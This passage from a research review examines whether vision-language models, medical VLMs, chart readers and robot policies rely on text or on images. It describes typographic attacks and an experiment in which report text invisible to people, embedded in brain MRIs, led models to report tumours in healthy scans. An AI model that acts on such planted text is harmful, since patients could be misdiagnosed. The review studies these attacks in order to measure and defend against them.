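- People usually name the right colour after a delay, whereas a model often gives the wrong answer. A standard language model does the same amount of computation for each token, so a delay could appear only if it reasoned at greater length.
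- People know that their task is to name the ink. Several of the model tests left this open.
- People can read some writing that models miss. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, overlaid text in sharp outlines on different text in soft shading. People read the shaded text in 96% of images, but six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, managed at most 1%. When a lower resolution removed the outlines, the models read the shaded text in at least 94% of images.

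The last result also limits the idea that models favour whatever is written. Both layers were words, and the sharper one hid the other.

The order of learning differs too. Children see and name colours for years before they learn to read, yet written words come to interfere with naming colours. In people, at least, written words do not have to be learned first to gain this influence.

### Training data or architecture?

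CLIP is evidence that this error does not require a pretrained language backbone. Its developers trained the image and text networks together from scratch, and written words in an image could still override the objects in it.

Westerhoff and colleagues provide more direct evidence for the role of data. Several of their encoders share the ViT-B-16 architecture and were trained on differently filtered versions of the same web collection, CommonPool.

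| How the developers filtered the training data | Accuracy on SCAM |
|---|---|
| Captions related to ImageNet's categories | 91.8% |
| Images similar to ImageNet's | 91.0% |
| Basic quality rules | 90.1% |
| No filter | 88.7% |
| LAION's rules, including a minimum CLIP score | 79.2% |
| High CLIP score | 71.2% |

The filter for high CLIP scores favours captions that repeat the words in the image, and it produced the encoder that written words misled most. But the filters also change how much data remains and how good the encoder is overall, so repeated words may not explain the whole difference.

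Changes in design had smaller effects in the closest comparisons. With the same training data, SigLIP encoders scored 75.8% and CLIP encoders scored 69.0%, and even this difference may come from SigLIP's training objective, which evaluates image-text pairs differently. An encoder that divides images into patches 32 pixels wide scored 74.7%, and one with 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%, perhaps because smaller patches make handwriting easier to read.

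The encoder only partly determines a VLM's answer. All the LLaVA models in the test use the same OpenAI encoder, which on its own chose the object in only 34% of cases, yet their accuracy ranges from 39.5% to 84.9%. The encoder must have passed on enough information about the object for the best model to answer correctly. That model also has the largest language backbone, but it should have done worse if a stronger backbone simply pulled answers towards words. However, the LLaVA models also differ in how they were trained, so the comparison does not isolate the backbone's effect.

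Westerhoff and colleagues also replaced the encoder in a LLaVA model with one that resisted attacks better, keeping the backbone and training the same. The new model was not clearly more robust, and it performed worse overall. Training data explains much of the difference between encoders, but how a VLM uses the encoder's output can matter just as much.

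## Medical images and charts: does a correct answer show that the image was used?

In a typographic attack, the words and the object support different answers, so the answer shows which one the model followed. Most benchmarks for medical images and charts contain no such conflict. A clinical history often suggests the diagnosis that the scan confirms, and a number printed above a bar gives the same value as the bar's height. A correct answer could come from the words, the image or both, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model used the image. A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

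### When the patient's record gives the diagnosis

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, note that models answer clinical image challenges more accurately when the description of the patient is more informative. They also cite a finding that more than a third of GPT-4V's correct answers on such challenges came with a flawed explanation, most often flawed in how the model understood the image.

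Relying on the description is dangerous when the description is wrong. Even a mild hint at the wrong diagnosis can make a model fail on cases it could diagnose from the image alone. When the text is highly informative, adding the image can leave accuracy unchanged or lower it.

Selective modality shifting deliberately creates a conflict between image and text. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) gave six open VLMs a medical image and the patient's written record, and asked them whether a chest X-ray was normal or whether an eye scan showed glaucoma. They then replaced either the record or the image with one from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis. On the X-rays, replacing the record turned more than 60% of the correct answers of Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5 into wrong ones, while replacing the image had little effect.

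Replacing either the record or the image makes the two disagree. In both tests the correct answer is still the original patient's, so it matches whichever input was not replaced. A model that always follows the record will therefore fail when the record is replaced and pass when the image is replaced.

The results clearly show that these models followed the text, but not that they overweighted it. The records for the X-rays were radiology reports, whose writers had seen the original image, so they were strong evidence about what the image showed. Many of the models also did badly with the image alone, and the evidence-strength explanation predicts that such a model will follow the report.

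Two smaller studies have the same ambiguity. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two cases of low back pain in which the history pointed to the main diagnosis and only the imaging revealed a second one. The models tended to identify the first and miss the second, but they would do the same if they couldn't read the scans. In *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* (2026), models followed the text and missed a bone tumour with a 13-centimetre mass. The images were smartphone photographs of a screen, with glare and distortion, and the study had no clean images for comparison.

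Text does not always contribute more than images. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* reports accuracy on 90 growths on the surface of the eye, some cancerous and some benign. Accuracy was 70.0% from images alone, 60.0% from experts' structured descriptions alone, and 78.9% from both. With so few cases the differences are uncertain, but they suggest that a model can use both sources when neither reveals the answer by itself.

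### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues removed the written record altogether, so the only text was a yes-or-no question such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. They tested eight open systems on 2,548 questions of three kinds:

- 452 questions about a finding that was present and that a radiologist had marked with a box
- 1,400 questions about findings that were present in 650 cases and absent in 750
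- 696 questions about whether a sentence from a report described the X-ray, of which 576 used a sentence with a deliberate error

Five of the systems were VLMs. Two were language models that received only the question, as controls. The last was a vision-only reference made up of simple classifiers, one per finding, that used the output of RAD-DINO, an X-ray image encoder.

The main test kept the question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. In an opposite-label swap, the new patient differed on the finding in question, so the correct answer changed. In a same-label swap, the correct answer stayed the same. The same-label swap is needed because some systems change their answers whenever the image changes, whatever it shows.

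The swap score uses only the questions that a system answered correctly with the original X-ray. It is the percentage of these answers that change after an opposite-label swap minus the percentage that change after a same-label swap. Lotfinia and colleagues call it the swap specificity premium. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its answers after opposite-label swaps and 25.7% after same-label swaps, for a score of 22.7. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% and 13.6%, for a score of 1.4, which is not reliably different from zero.

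A system that reads every X-ray correctly would have D = 100 and S = 0, for a score of 100. A system that always says yes would have D and S both at 0, and one that flips a coin would have both at 50, so each would score 0. The score also equals sensitivity (the percentage of present findings that a system detects) plus specificity (the percentage of absent findings that it correctly rules out) minus 100, with both measured on the replacement X-rays.

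All results in the table are percentages except the score. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50.

| System | Input | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy, questions that need the image | Answers changed, opposite label | Answers changed, same label | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | X-ray | 72.2 | 66.0 | 59.5 | 17.7 | 41.8 |
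| Gemma-4-26B | Both | 68.8 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 22.3 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Both | 58.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both | 65.0 | 61.0 | 48.4 | 25.7 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Both | 46.6 | 48.9 | 15.0 | 13.6 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Both | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3 | 53.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question | 40.7 | 43.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

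The vision-only reference could not judge report sentences, so its scores cover only the questions about findings. Gemma-4's score differs slightly from D − S because it declined to answer some questions.

Three of the five VLMs clearly used the image, but when the new X-ray made their originally correct answers wrong, they still repeated about half of them. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question. Each of the eight systems fell into the same group as before on a second collection of 1,380 questions.

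### High accuracy without an image

The text-only model MedGemma-27B-text answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral-Small-4, both of which received the X-rays. It answered yes to 92.6% of the questions about findings. Because of this habit, it scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4. On the 1,400 more evenly divided questions, it scored 46.4%, less than the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering no.

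Balanced accuracy removes most of this advantage. On questions that need the image, Gemma-4 scored 10.4 points higher than the text-only model and Qwen3-VL scored 7.7 points higher, so seeing the X-ray gave a real but small gain. On the report sentences, both VLMs were nearly 30 points more accurate than the text-only model, but their balanced accuracy did not differ significantly from the text-only model's. Most of those sentences contained an error, so a tendency to say no would raise accuracy even if the model read the image no better.

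A comparison with doctors can mislead in the same way. Three radiologists read 80 X-rays of varying difficulty in which the finding was always present. They identified it in 59 to 81% of cases, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answered yes.

Many earlier studies tested whether a model needs the image by removing it, but this mostly measures the model's default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every X-ray with a photograph of a cat. Whenever the three VLMs that use the image answered a question about a finding, they said no, so their accuracy was the share of those questions for which "no" was correct. Gemma-4 usually declined to answer, explaining that there was "no chest". Swapping in an image with different evidence would show whether a model responds to that evidence.

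### How much is weak perception?

An unchanged answer after an opposite-label swap does not show whether the model ignored the new X-ray or misread it. Misreading can be common, since the vision-only reference, which never received the wording of the question, changed only 59.5% of its correct answers when the finding changed. Gemma-4 changed 53.6%, not much lower. Weak perception could therefore account for a large part of the VLMs' failures.

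The vision-only classifiers can still have a prior, because each learned how common its finding was in the training data. The labels are also imperfect because they come from written reports. Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 X-rays and agreed with the labels in 86.0% and 82.0% of cases, and with each other in 81.0%. The eight systems scored 50 to 73%.

The radiologists' results suggest a more realistic ceiling for the swap score than 100. On a balanced set, sensitivity plus specificity is twice the accuracy, so a reader with 86% accuracy would score about 2 × 86 − 100 = 72, and one with 82% would score about 64. The vision-only reference scored 42, and the three VLMs that used the image scored 23 to 31. The gap between the radiologists and the vision-only reference can't come from reliance on the question's wording. The smaller gap between the reference and the VLMs might, but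 it might also be due to RAD-DINO specialising in X-rays, which most of the VLMs' encoders do not.

The results also varied by finding. After an opposite-label swap, the four systems that used the image changed 67 to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2 to 6%. The same system may therefore rely on the image for one diagnosis and hardly use it for another.

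Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. For comparison, they covered an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirror-image position in the chest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

| System | Marked region covered | Equal area elsewhere covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
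| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Vision-only reference | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Covering the marked region mattered more for all four systems, so their answers depended partly on the relevant part of the image. But the percentages are a poor measure of how much a system uses the image. The vision-only reference had only the image to go on, yet it changed the fewest answers, presumably because the rest of the X-ray still contained enough clues. The radiologists also differed. On 100 of these cases, covering the region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's.

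A model's confidence cannot replace such tests. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82.3% in correct answers that depended on the marked region and 93.5% in those that did not. The other systems that used the image showed the same pattern, so trusting only the most confident answers would not select the ones based on the marked evidence.

### Report text inside a brain scan

In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when text inside a medical image states an answer, which the X-ray questions did not do. They asked ten VLMs whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. In one condition, the image also contained the visible text of a radiology report. In another, the text was too faint for people to see, but the models could still read it.

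| Condition | Median accuracy | Healthy scans in which the median model reported a tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 69% | 41% |
| Visible report text | not given | 100% |
| Hidden text | 43% | 84% |
| Hidden text, with a warning in the prompt | 56% | 67% |

With the visible text, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy scan. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding with everyday photographs that written words misled models most when the words were relevant to the question. A report is highly relevant because it states the diagnosis directly.

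These models performed poorly even on clean scans, where the median model reported a tumour in 41% of healthy brains, and none of the ten had been validated for diagnosis. Their visual evidence was probably weak, which would make it easy for text to override. Believing a report that appears on a scan is also not obviously irrational. Trusting hidden text is harder to justify, since legitimate reports have no reason to be invisible, but a model that receives the text as ordinary words may be unable to tell that people can't see it. A warning in the prompt helped only partly, and three models still reported a tumour in every healthy scan. Akbasli and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards outside the model, such as detecting text in images before the model receives them and checking where each image came from.

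### Reading a number or measuring a bar

Charts make it easier to separate words from visual evidence, because a researcher can redraw a chart and know the right answer exactly. *ChartAgent* (2025) distinguishes annotated charts, which print the values next to the bars or points, from unannotated ones. A model only has to find and copy the right number to answer from an annotated chart, but on an unannotated chart it has to measure the bars or points themselves.

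Suppose an axis runs from 0 to 60 over a height of 240 pixels, and a bar is 120 pixels tall. The bar's value is 60 × 120/240 = 30. If the axis ran from 0 to 20 instead, the same bar would show 10. Measuring the bar therefore requires both its height and the numbers on the axis, which are symbolic cues.

*In-Depth and In-Breadth* (2025) points out that a high score on a benchmark of mostly annotated charts may show little more than an ability to read text. *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by drawing 1,000 datasets, each with at most five data points, in several ways and asking the same ten kinds of question about every version. GPT-4o answered 85.0% correctly when the bars had printed values and 53.4% when they did not. Its accuracy was 17.6% when only the length of a mark, and not its position on an axis,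 showed the value.

Charts without printed numbers are harder for anyone to read, so the drop in accuracy alone does not prove that a model neglects the bars. In *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested people as well as models. Their benchmark, CRBench, has 2,453 questions about charts without printed values and accepts answers within 2% of the true value. People answered 78.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 66.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 55.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.7% for GPT-4o.

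Accuracy depended heavily on the type of chart. On computer-generated bar charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 84%, close to people's 90%. On radar charts, where values lie along spokes around a centre, it scored 27% and people scored 84%. A small model can therefore learn to measure bars quite well without learning to measure in general. It also beat GPT-4o by a wide margin, which suggests that training matters more here than size.

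### How two models measure a bar

A model could give the right value for an unlabelled bar by guessing from the numbers on the axis. In *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) looked for the measurement inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B. They drew 500 plain bar charts with invented words as labels, so the models could not know the values from elsewhere, and asked for the exact value of each bar. Both models were right about 97% of the time.

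The researchers then edited one part of the chart at a time. When they changed the height of the bar, the legend or the labels under the bars, the models answered correctly both before and after the edit in about 95% of cases. Edits that did not affect the bar in question almost never affected the answers. When the researchers changed the axis scale, the models were right both times in only 72% of cases for Qwen and 85% for InternVL.

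To find where the models keep the relevant information, Niu and colleagues copied internal states from the run on the original chart into the run on the edited one. They measured how far this moved the model back to the original answer. Let M be the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the new one. M_o is its value for the original chart, M_c for the edited chart, and M_p for the edited chart with the copied states. The restoration is

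R = (M_p − M_c) / (M_o − M_c)

For example, if M_o = 6, M_c = −4 and M_p = 4, then R = 8/10 = 0.8, so the copied states restored 80% of the original preference.

When the edit changed a bar's height, copying the states from the area around the top of the bar gave an average R of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.94 for InternVL. Copying the states from the unchanged body of the bar gave only 0.33 and 0.49. The answer therefore depended mainly on the top of the bar, the part a person would compare with the axis.

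A further test combined the states for the bar's height from one edited chart with the states for the axis from another. Suppose the original bar reaches halfway up an axis that ends at 40, so its value is 20. In one edited chart, the bar reaches three quarters of the way up, for a value of 30. In the other, the axis ends at 20, for a value of 10. A bar three quarters of the way up an axis that ends at 20 has a value of 15, which doesn't match either edited chart. Both models shifted towards such combined answers, although Qwen did so less strongly than when both sets of states came from a single chart.

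This is good evidence that VLMs can measure instead of only copying numbers. It applies only to simple charts that both models read correctly, because Niu and colleagues left out the failures. It doesn't show whether the models would still measure if they could answer more easily by reading a printed value.

### New data for the same question

In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) applied the image swap to charts. They took 440 questions from three benchmarks, recreated each chart in code, and produced ten versions with different data. The question normally stayed the same, but the right answer changed. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original charts and on the versions with new data.

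| Model | ChartQA: original | ChartQA: new data | CharXiv: original | CharXiv: new data | ChartMuseum: original | ChartMuseum: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7 | 91.6 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 70.4 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7 | 90.5 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.7 | 89.7 | 68.2 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.7 | 88.2 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 38.0 | 33.9 |

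On ChartQA, which has mostly conventional charts, the models did nearly as well with new data, so their original answers must have come largely from the charts. On ChartMuseum, which has more varied charts and harder visual questions, the three commercial models lost 15 to 20 points with new data. These models scored 70 to 72% on recreated charts with the original data, so recreating the charts did not cause the drop.

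The drop on ChartMuseum could mean that the models had relied on shortcuts or remembered the original charts. But new data can also make a question harder, for example when two lines that were far apart now cross. Jiang and colleagues found the most failures where the new chart required a different kind of visual reasoning, which suggests that limited visual skill explains at least part of the drop.

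Pairs of similar charts can also be used to train models. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the detail in each chart that determined the answer, such as which of two bars was taller. They then trained models to prefer the answer that matched the chart shown over the answer that matched the other chart in the pair. With 4,000 pairs, average accuracy on CharXiv rose from 61.4% to 68.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 73.6% to 75.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

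This training changed only the language backbone, so the encoder and connector must already have passed on enough detail for the additional correct answers. The model had previously missed these questions because of how the backbone used the visual information.

### False captions and missing labels

The text around a chart can contradict it, for example when a document system attaches a caption to the wrong figure. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested eight VLMs on 250 scientific figures. They inserted two or three plausible false claims into the captions and asked the models to describe the figures. They also asked questions that assumed a wrong number, usually 20 to 30% off. One question assumed that a bar was at about 20 when it was at 14.

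The best models were mostly unaffected by the false captions. GPT-5.2's descriptions scored 91.3 out of 100 with the false captions and 91.6 with the true ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score for resisting false information, at 0.91 out of 1. Phi-4 Multimodal scored only 0.05 on the false captions, meaning it repeated nearly all of the false claims.

The models differed more when the evidence was missing. Oamen and colleagues blurred labels that a reader could not work out from the rest of the figure, then asked the models to read them. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of cases, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%. When the label "Academic Funding" was blurred in one chart, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure. The two models described clear figures about equally well, so that ability did not predict whether they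 would notice that a label was unreadable.

No published test appears to print a false value on a bar while leaving its height and the axis correct. Such a test would be the closest chart equivalent of a typographic attack. If a bar reached 30 on the axis but had "50" printed above it, a model's answer would show whether it had copied the label or measured the bar. The question would have to ask how high the bar reaches on the axis. Printed values are normally more precise than measurements, so a model that answered "50" to an ordinary question about the bar's value would not clearly be wrong.

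### Charts that mislead the eye

Some charts have accurate numbers but a misleading visual design. A common trick is to turn the vertical axis upside down, so that a rising quantity appears as a falling line. A model that judges by the slope will get the trend backwards, although it could have read the correct trend from the numbers on the axis. Here the model gives too little weight to a symbolic cue, which is the reverse of the usual error.

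Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, built a benchmark of 1,600 charts in pairs, with each pair showing the same data in a fair version and a misleading one. The eight kinds of misleading design included shortened axes, stretched proportions, three-dimensional pie charts and confusing colours. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the design from a model's ordinary mistakes in reading charts. In one example with an inverted axis, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a moderate decrease where the data showed a moderate increase.

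All ten VLMs in the study were vulnerable to misleading chart designs to some extent. Mahbub and colleagues then had the models extract and organise the chart's structure and data before answering. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's deception score, which measures how far the misleading designs shifted its answers, from 0.099 to 0.024. Converting the image into symbols helped here, but a model that accepts a false caption needs to examine the image more closely. A general instruction to trust the image, or to trust the text, would therefore correct one of these errors and worsen the other.

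Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Mirage*, built a system that keeps visual and textual evidence separate until the final step. One part inspects enlarged sections of the chart, such as the axes and the legend, for signs of manipulation, without being told the question. Another extracts the printed text and numbers. The final step compares the two reports and answers the question. On a benchmark of misleading charts, Qwen3-VL-8B alone scored 45.6%, and the full system built on it scored 74.4%. Much of the gain came with training on worked examples, so the separation doesn't account for all of it.

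The system's rules treat a number printed directly on a bar or point as ground truth, and treat values estimated from the axis as less reliable. That is sensible for charts that distort accurate data, but it also means the system would probably accept a falsified label.

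## Robot policies: why some ignore the instruction instead

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output movements. Many of them ignore the instruction altogether, whereas VLMs that misread a deceptive chart only give too little weight to its printed numbers. A robot often repeats the task it was trained to do in a scene, whatever the instruction. VLAs contain the same kind of language backbone as VLMs, so this behaviour suggests that learning from text does not make models favour words in general.

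### How a VLA learns from demonstrations

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic design that VLAs share. A pretrained VLM processes the images and the instruction. Then either the VLM outputs the movements as tokens, or a separate network called an action expert computes them from the VLM's internal states. The policy in *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) has an action expert with 860 million parameters that plans 50 steps of movement at a time. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of those steps before switching to a newer plan.

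To train a VLA, developers record people steering a robot through tasks and teach the model to reproduce the movements. Many action experts learn by flow matching, which mixes a demonstrated movement a with random noise a₀ to get a_t = (1 − t)a₀ + ta, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the demonstrated movement). The network receives this mixture along with the images and the instruction, and learns to predict a − a₀, the change from the noise to the movement. To act, the policy starts from new noise and applies its predictions in a few steps.

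The error score measures only the movement, so a policy that infers the task from the scene scores as well as one that reads the instruction if both move correctly. The task is easy to infer because, as *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out, operators usually repeat one task many times in a fixed scene. When a cabinet is in view, for example, the instruction is nearly always "open the cabinet".

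Combining many datasets does not solve the problem if each has its own scenes and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings. Each dataset had far less visual variety than ordinary image collections, and the datasets barely overlapped.

They also calculated how strongly viewpoint and task depend on each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, in a collection of two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints or tasks. The dependence is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. With one viewpoint and one task per dataset, C = 0 and the dependence is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C = 8 and the dependence falls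 to 1/3. Even then, the viewpoint reveals which dataset a recording comes from and so rules out half the tasks, a clue that only overlap between the datasets can remove.

### When the instruction adds no information

Conditional mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another to someone who already knows a third. Here it is the amount that the instruction ℓ reveals about the correct action a, once the scene v is known:

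I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v)

As before, H is the uncertainty that remains once the terms after the bar are known. The result can't exceed H(ℓ | v), so an instruction that is obvious from the scene adds nothing, just as an image adds little when the question already predicts the answer. Suppose the demonstrations contain two equally common tasks, putting a bowl in a drawer and putting it on a stove:

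| Demonstrations | Uncertainty given the scene | Uncertainty given scene and action | Information the instruction adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks equally often in one kitchen | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% drawer in kitchen A, 90% stove in kitchen B | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Only drawer in kitchen A, only stove in kitchen B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the demonstrations in the last row, a policy can imitate every movement perfectly without the instruction.

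Lian and colleagues conclude that such data turn a VLA into a vision-only policy. The mathematics supports only the weaker claim that the policy does not need to learn the instruction. It could still learn it, because in much robot data the instruction alone also identifies the task, as Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) note in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. In the example, "put the bowl in the drawer" always goes with kitchen A and the same movement, so a policy could learn to use either the instruction or the scene.

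### Policies that succeed without instructions

To test how well a policy can infer its task from the scene, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA on images alone. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions.

They repeated the test on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of its four groups of tasks, the scene usually identifies the task, but in the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on three policies trained with instructions, removing the instruction at test time. In the table, the number before each slash is the success rate in per cent with the instruction, and the number after it is the rate without.

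| Policy | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues' policy, retrained without instructions | 97.8 / 90.2 | 98.8 / 99.6 | 92.0 / 86.0 | 97.4 / 9.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 / 83.2 | 98.4 / 98.2 | 94.5 / 85.0 | 97.9 / 10.0 |
| π0 | 96.8 / 28.0 | 98.8 / 26.8 | 85.2 / 15.6 | 95.8 / 3.4 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 / 68.2 | 98.2 / 56.6 | 92.4 / 71.6 | 98.0 / 10.2 |

All the policies failed on LIBERO-Goal without instructions. On the other task groups, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without them, while π0's success rate fell by more than half. A policy can therefore depend on an instruction even when it is redundant. However, an empty instruction is unlike anything in training, which may explain some of π0's failures.

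Performance without instructions also fell sharply when the scenes changed. Lian and colleagues trained on recordings of real robots and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different. The policy trained without instructions fitted its training data fairly well but had almost no success in the simulator. The ordinary version, trained with instructions, succeeded 55.2% of the time, so it had learned to make some use of language. Success rose to 66.5% with an added training objective that rewarded internal action representations from which the model could infer the instruction.

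### New instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues tested what a robot does when the instruction and the scene conflict, which removing the instruction doesn't show. They wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background during training. They recorded whether the robot touched the requested object or the one from the scene's usual task, and which task it completed. The table gives averages in per cent.

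| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Completed requested task | Completed usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

A lack of skill may partly explain the low success on requested tasks, since the policies had not practised them and some of the objects were new. But a robot that completes the usual task instead has followed the scene rather than the instruction.

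In one set of 15 tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the usual object. The robot then touched the requested object in 64.4% of episodes, up from 39.0%, and its success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could therefore act on many of the instructions once the usual object was gone, although a less cluttered scene may also have helped.

### Swapping the instruction

Xie and Alanwar tested whether a policy uses the instruction only where it needs to. To create a conflict, they started a LIBERO episode from one task's usual scene but gave the instruction for another task that was possible there. Software then checked which task the robot completed. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, including tests without a conflict, and 5,400 with π0.5.

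In LIBERO-Goal, only the instruction identifies the task. The table shows how often (in per cent) the robot completed the requested task there as the instruction's wording became less readable.

| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97 | 97 |
| Paraphrase | 97 | 96 |
| Only the content words | 74 | 82 |
| 30% of words deleted | 67 | 77 |
| Random letters or nothing | 10–13 | 7–12 |

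Even the successes in the last row were accidental. Without a readable instruction, the policies fell back on a default task, such as turning on the stove, which was sometimes the requested one.

LIBERO-Object gave the opposite result for OpenVLA-OFT. Each LIBERO-Object task has its own arrangement of objects, so the layout identifies the task. When the instruction named a different object in view, OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0 to 1% of episodes and the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. Xie and Alanwar also tested a single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all four LIBERO task groups. It followed 98% of swapped instructions on LIBERO-Goal and none on LIBERO-Object, so the same network can follow or ignore language depending on the scene.

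π0.5 did not ignore the instruction in the same way. On LIBERO-Object it completed the requested task in 28% of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. When the instruction was unreadable, it still succeeded at the usual task in 62 to 72% of episodes, compared with 97 to 100% for OpenVLA-OFT. It had kept some reliance on a redundant instruction, and the conflict then often left it unable to complete either task.

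Xie and Alanwar couldn't swap instructions in LIBERO-Spatial because its ten tasks share one goal and differ only in where the objects start. With unreadable instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on these tasks 61 to 64% of the time and π0.5 succeeded 76 to 79% of the time. The pattern across the three groups fits the training-data explanation, but the groups also differ in ways other than how much the instruction adds.

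### A coloured square that the policy did not learn

To test for a causal effect, Xie and Alanwar added a redundant visual cue to the training data. They fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on 428 LIBERO-Goal demonstrations with a coloured square in a corner of the main camera image. Each of the ten tasks had its own colour, so the square identified the task in every training frame. They trained a control model on the same demonstrations without the square.

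Making the instruction redundant was not enough to make the model trained with squares ignore it. The model obeyed 92% of swapped instructions even when the square indicated the scene's usual task, almost the same as the control's 93%. With unreadable instructions, it completed the task that the square indicated in only 7 to 8% of episodes, compared with 3 to 6% for the control. Removing the square or changing its colour to match the instruction shifted the results by no more than five percentage points.

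The data made the instruction unnecessary, but the policy kept using it and never learned to use the square instead. This is evidence against the simplest version of the training-data explanation. Xie and Alanwar attribute the result to modality competition. In their account, the base model already responded to instructions, so the language pathway fitted the demonstrations before the square could gain any influence.

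That supports the architecture explanation's claim that a head start matters, but not that language always has one. OpenVLA-OFT had a pretrained language backbone on LIBERO-Object too, yet it followed the layout instead of the instruction. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the vision encoder already represented the layout well, which gave vision the head start.

The square may also have been too weak a cue. It covered about 1.6% of one camera image, and fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a policy with a pretrained language pathway will resist every new visual cue.

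### Visual cues that policies do learn

Robot policies can follow visual cues instead of the instruction when the visual cues are larger. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on a real robot, always pairing each of two instructions with its own camera viewpoint. When they gave the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first task. They suggest that networks learn large differences in their input first, and that robot datasets differ more in their images than in the wording of their instructions.

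Gerigk and colleagues compared several VLAs trained on the same demonstrations of two tasks. They paired each task with its own viewpoint in one experiment and its own background colour in another. They then swapped the pairings. The table shows how often, in per cent, each policy attempted the task that the visual cue indicated and how often it completed the requested one.

| Policy | Viewpoint: followed cue | Viewpoint: completed requested task | Background: followed cue | Background: completed requested task |
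|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| SmolVLA without earlier robot training | 17 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA with an older VLM | 45 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
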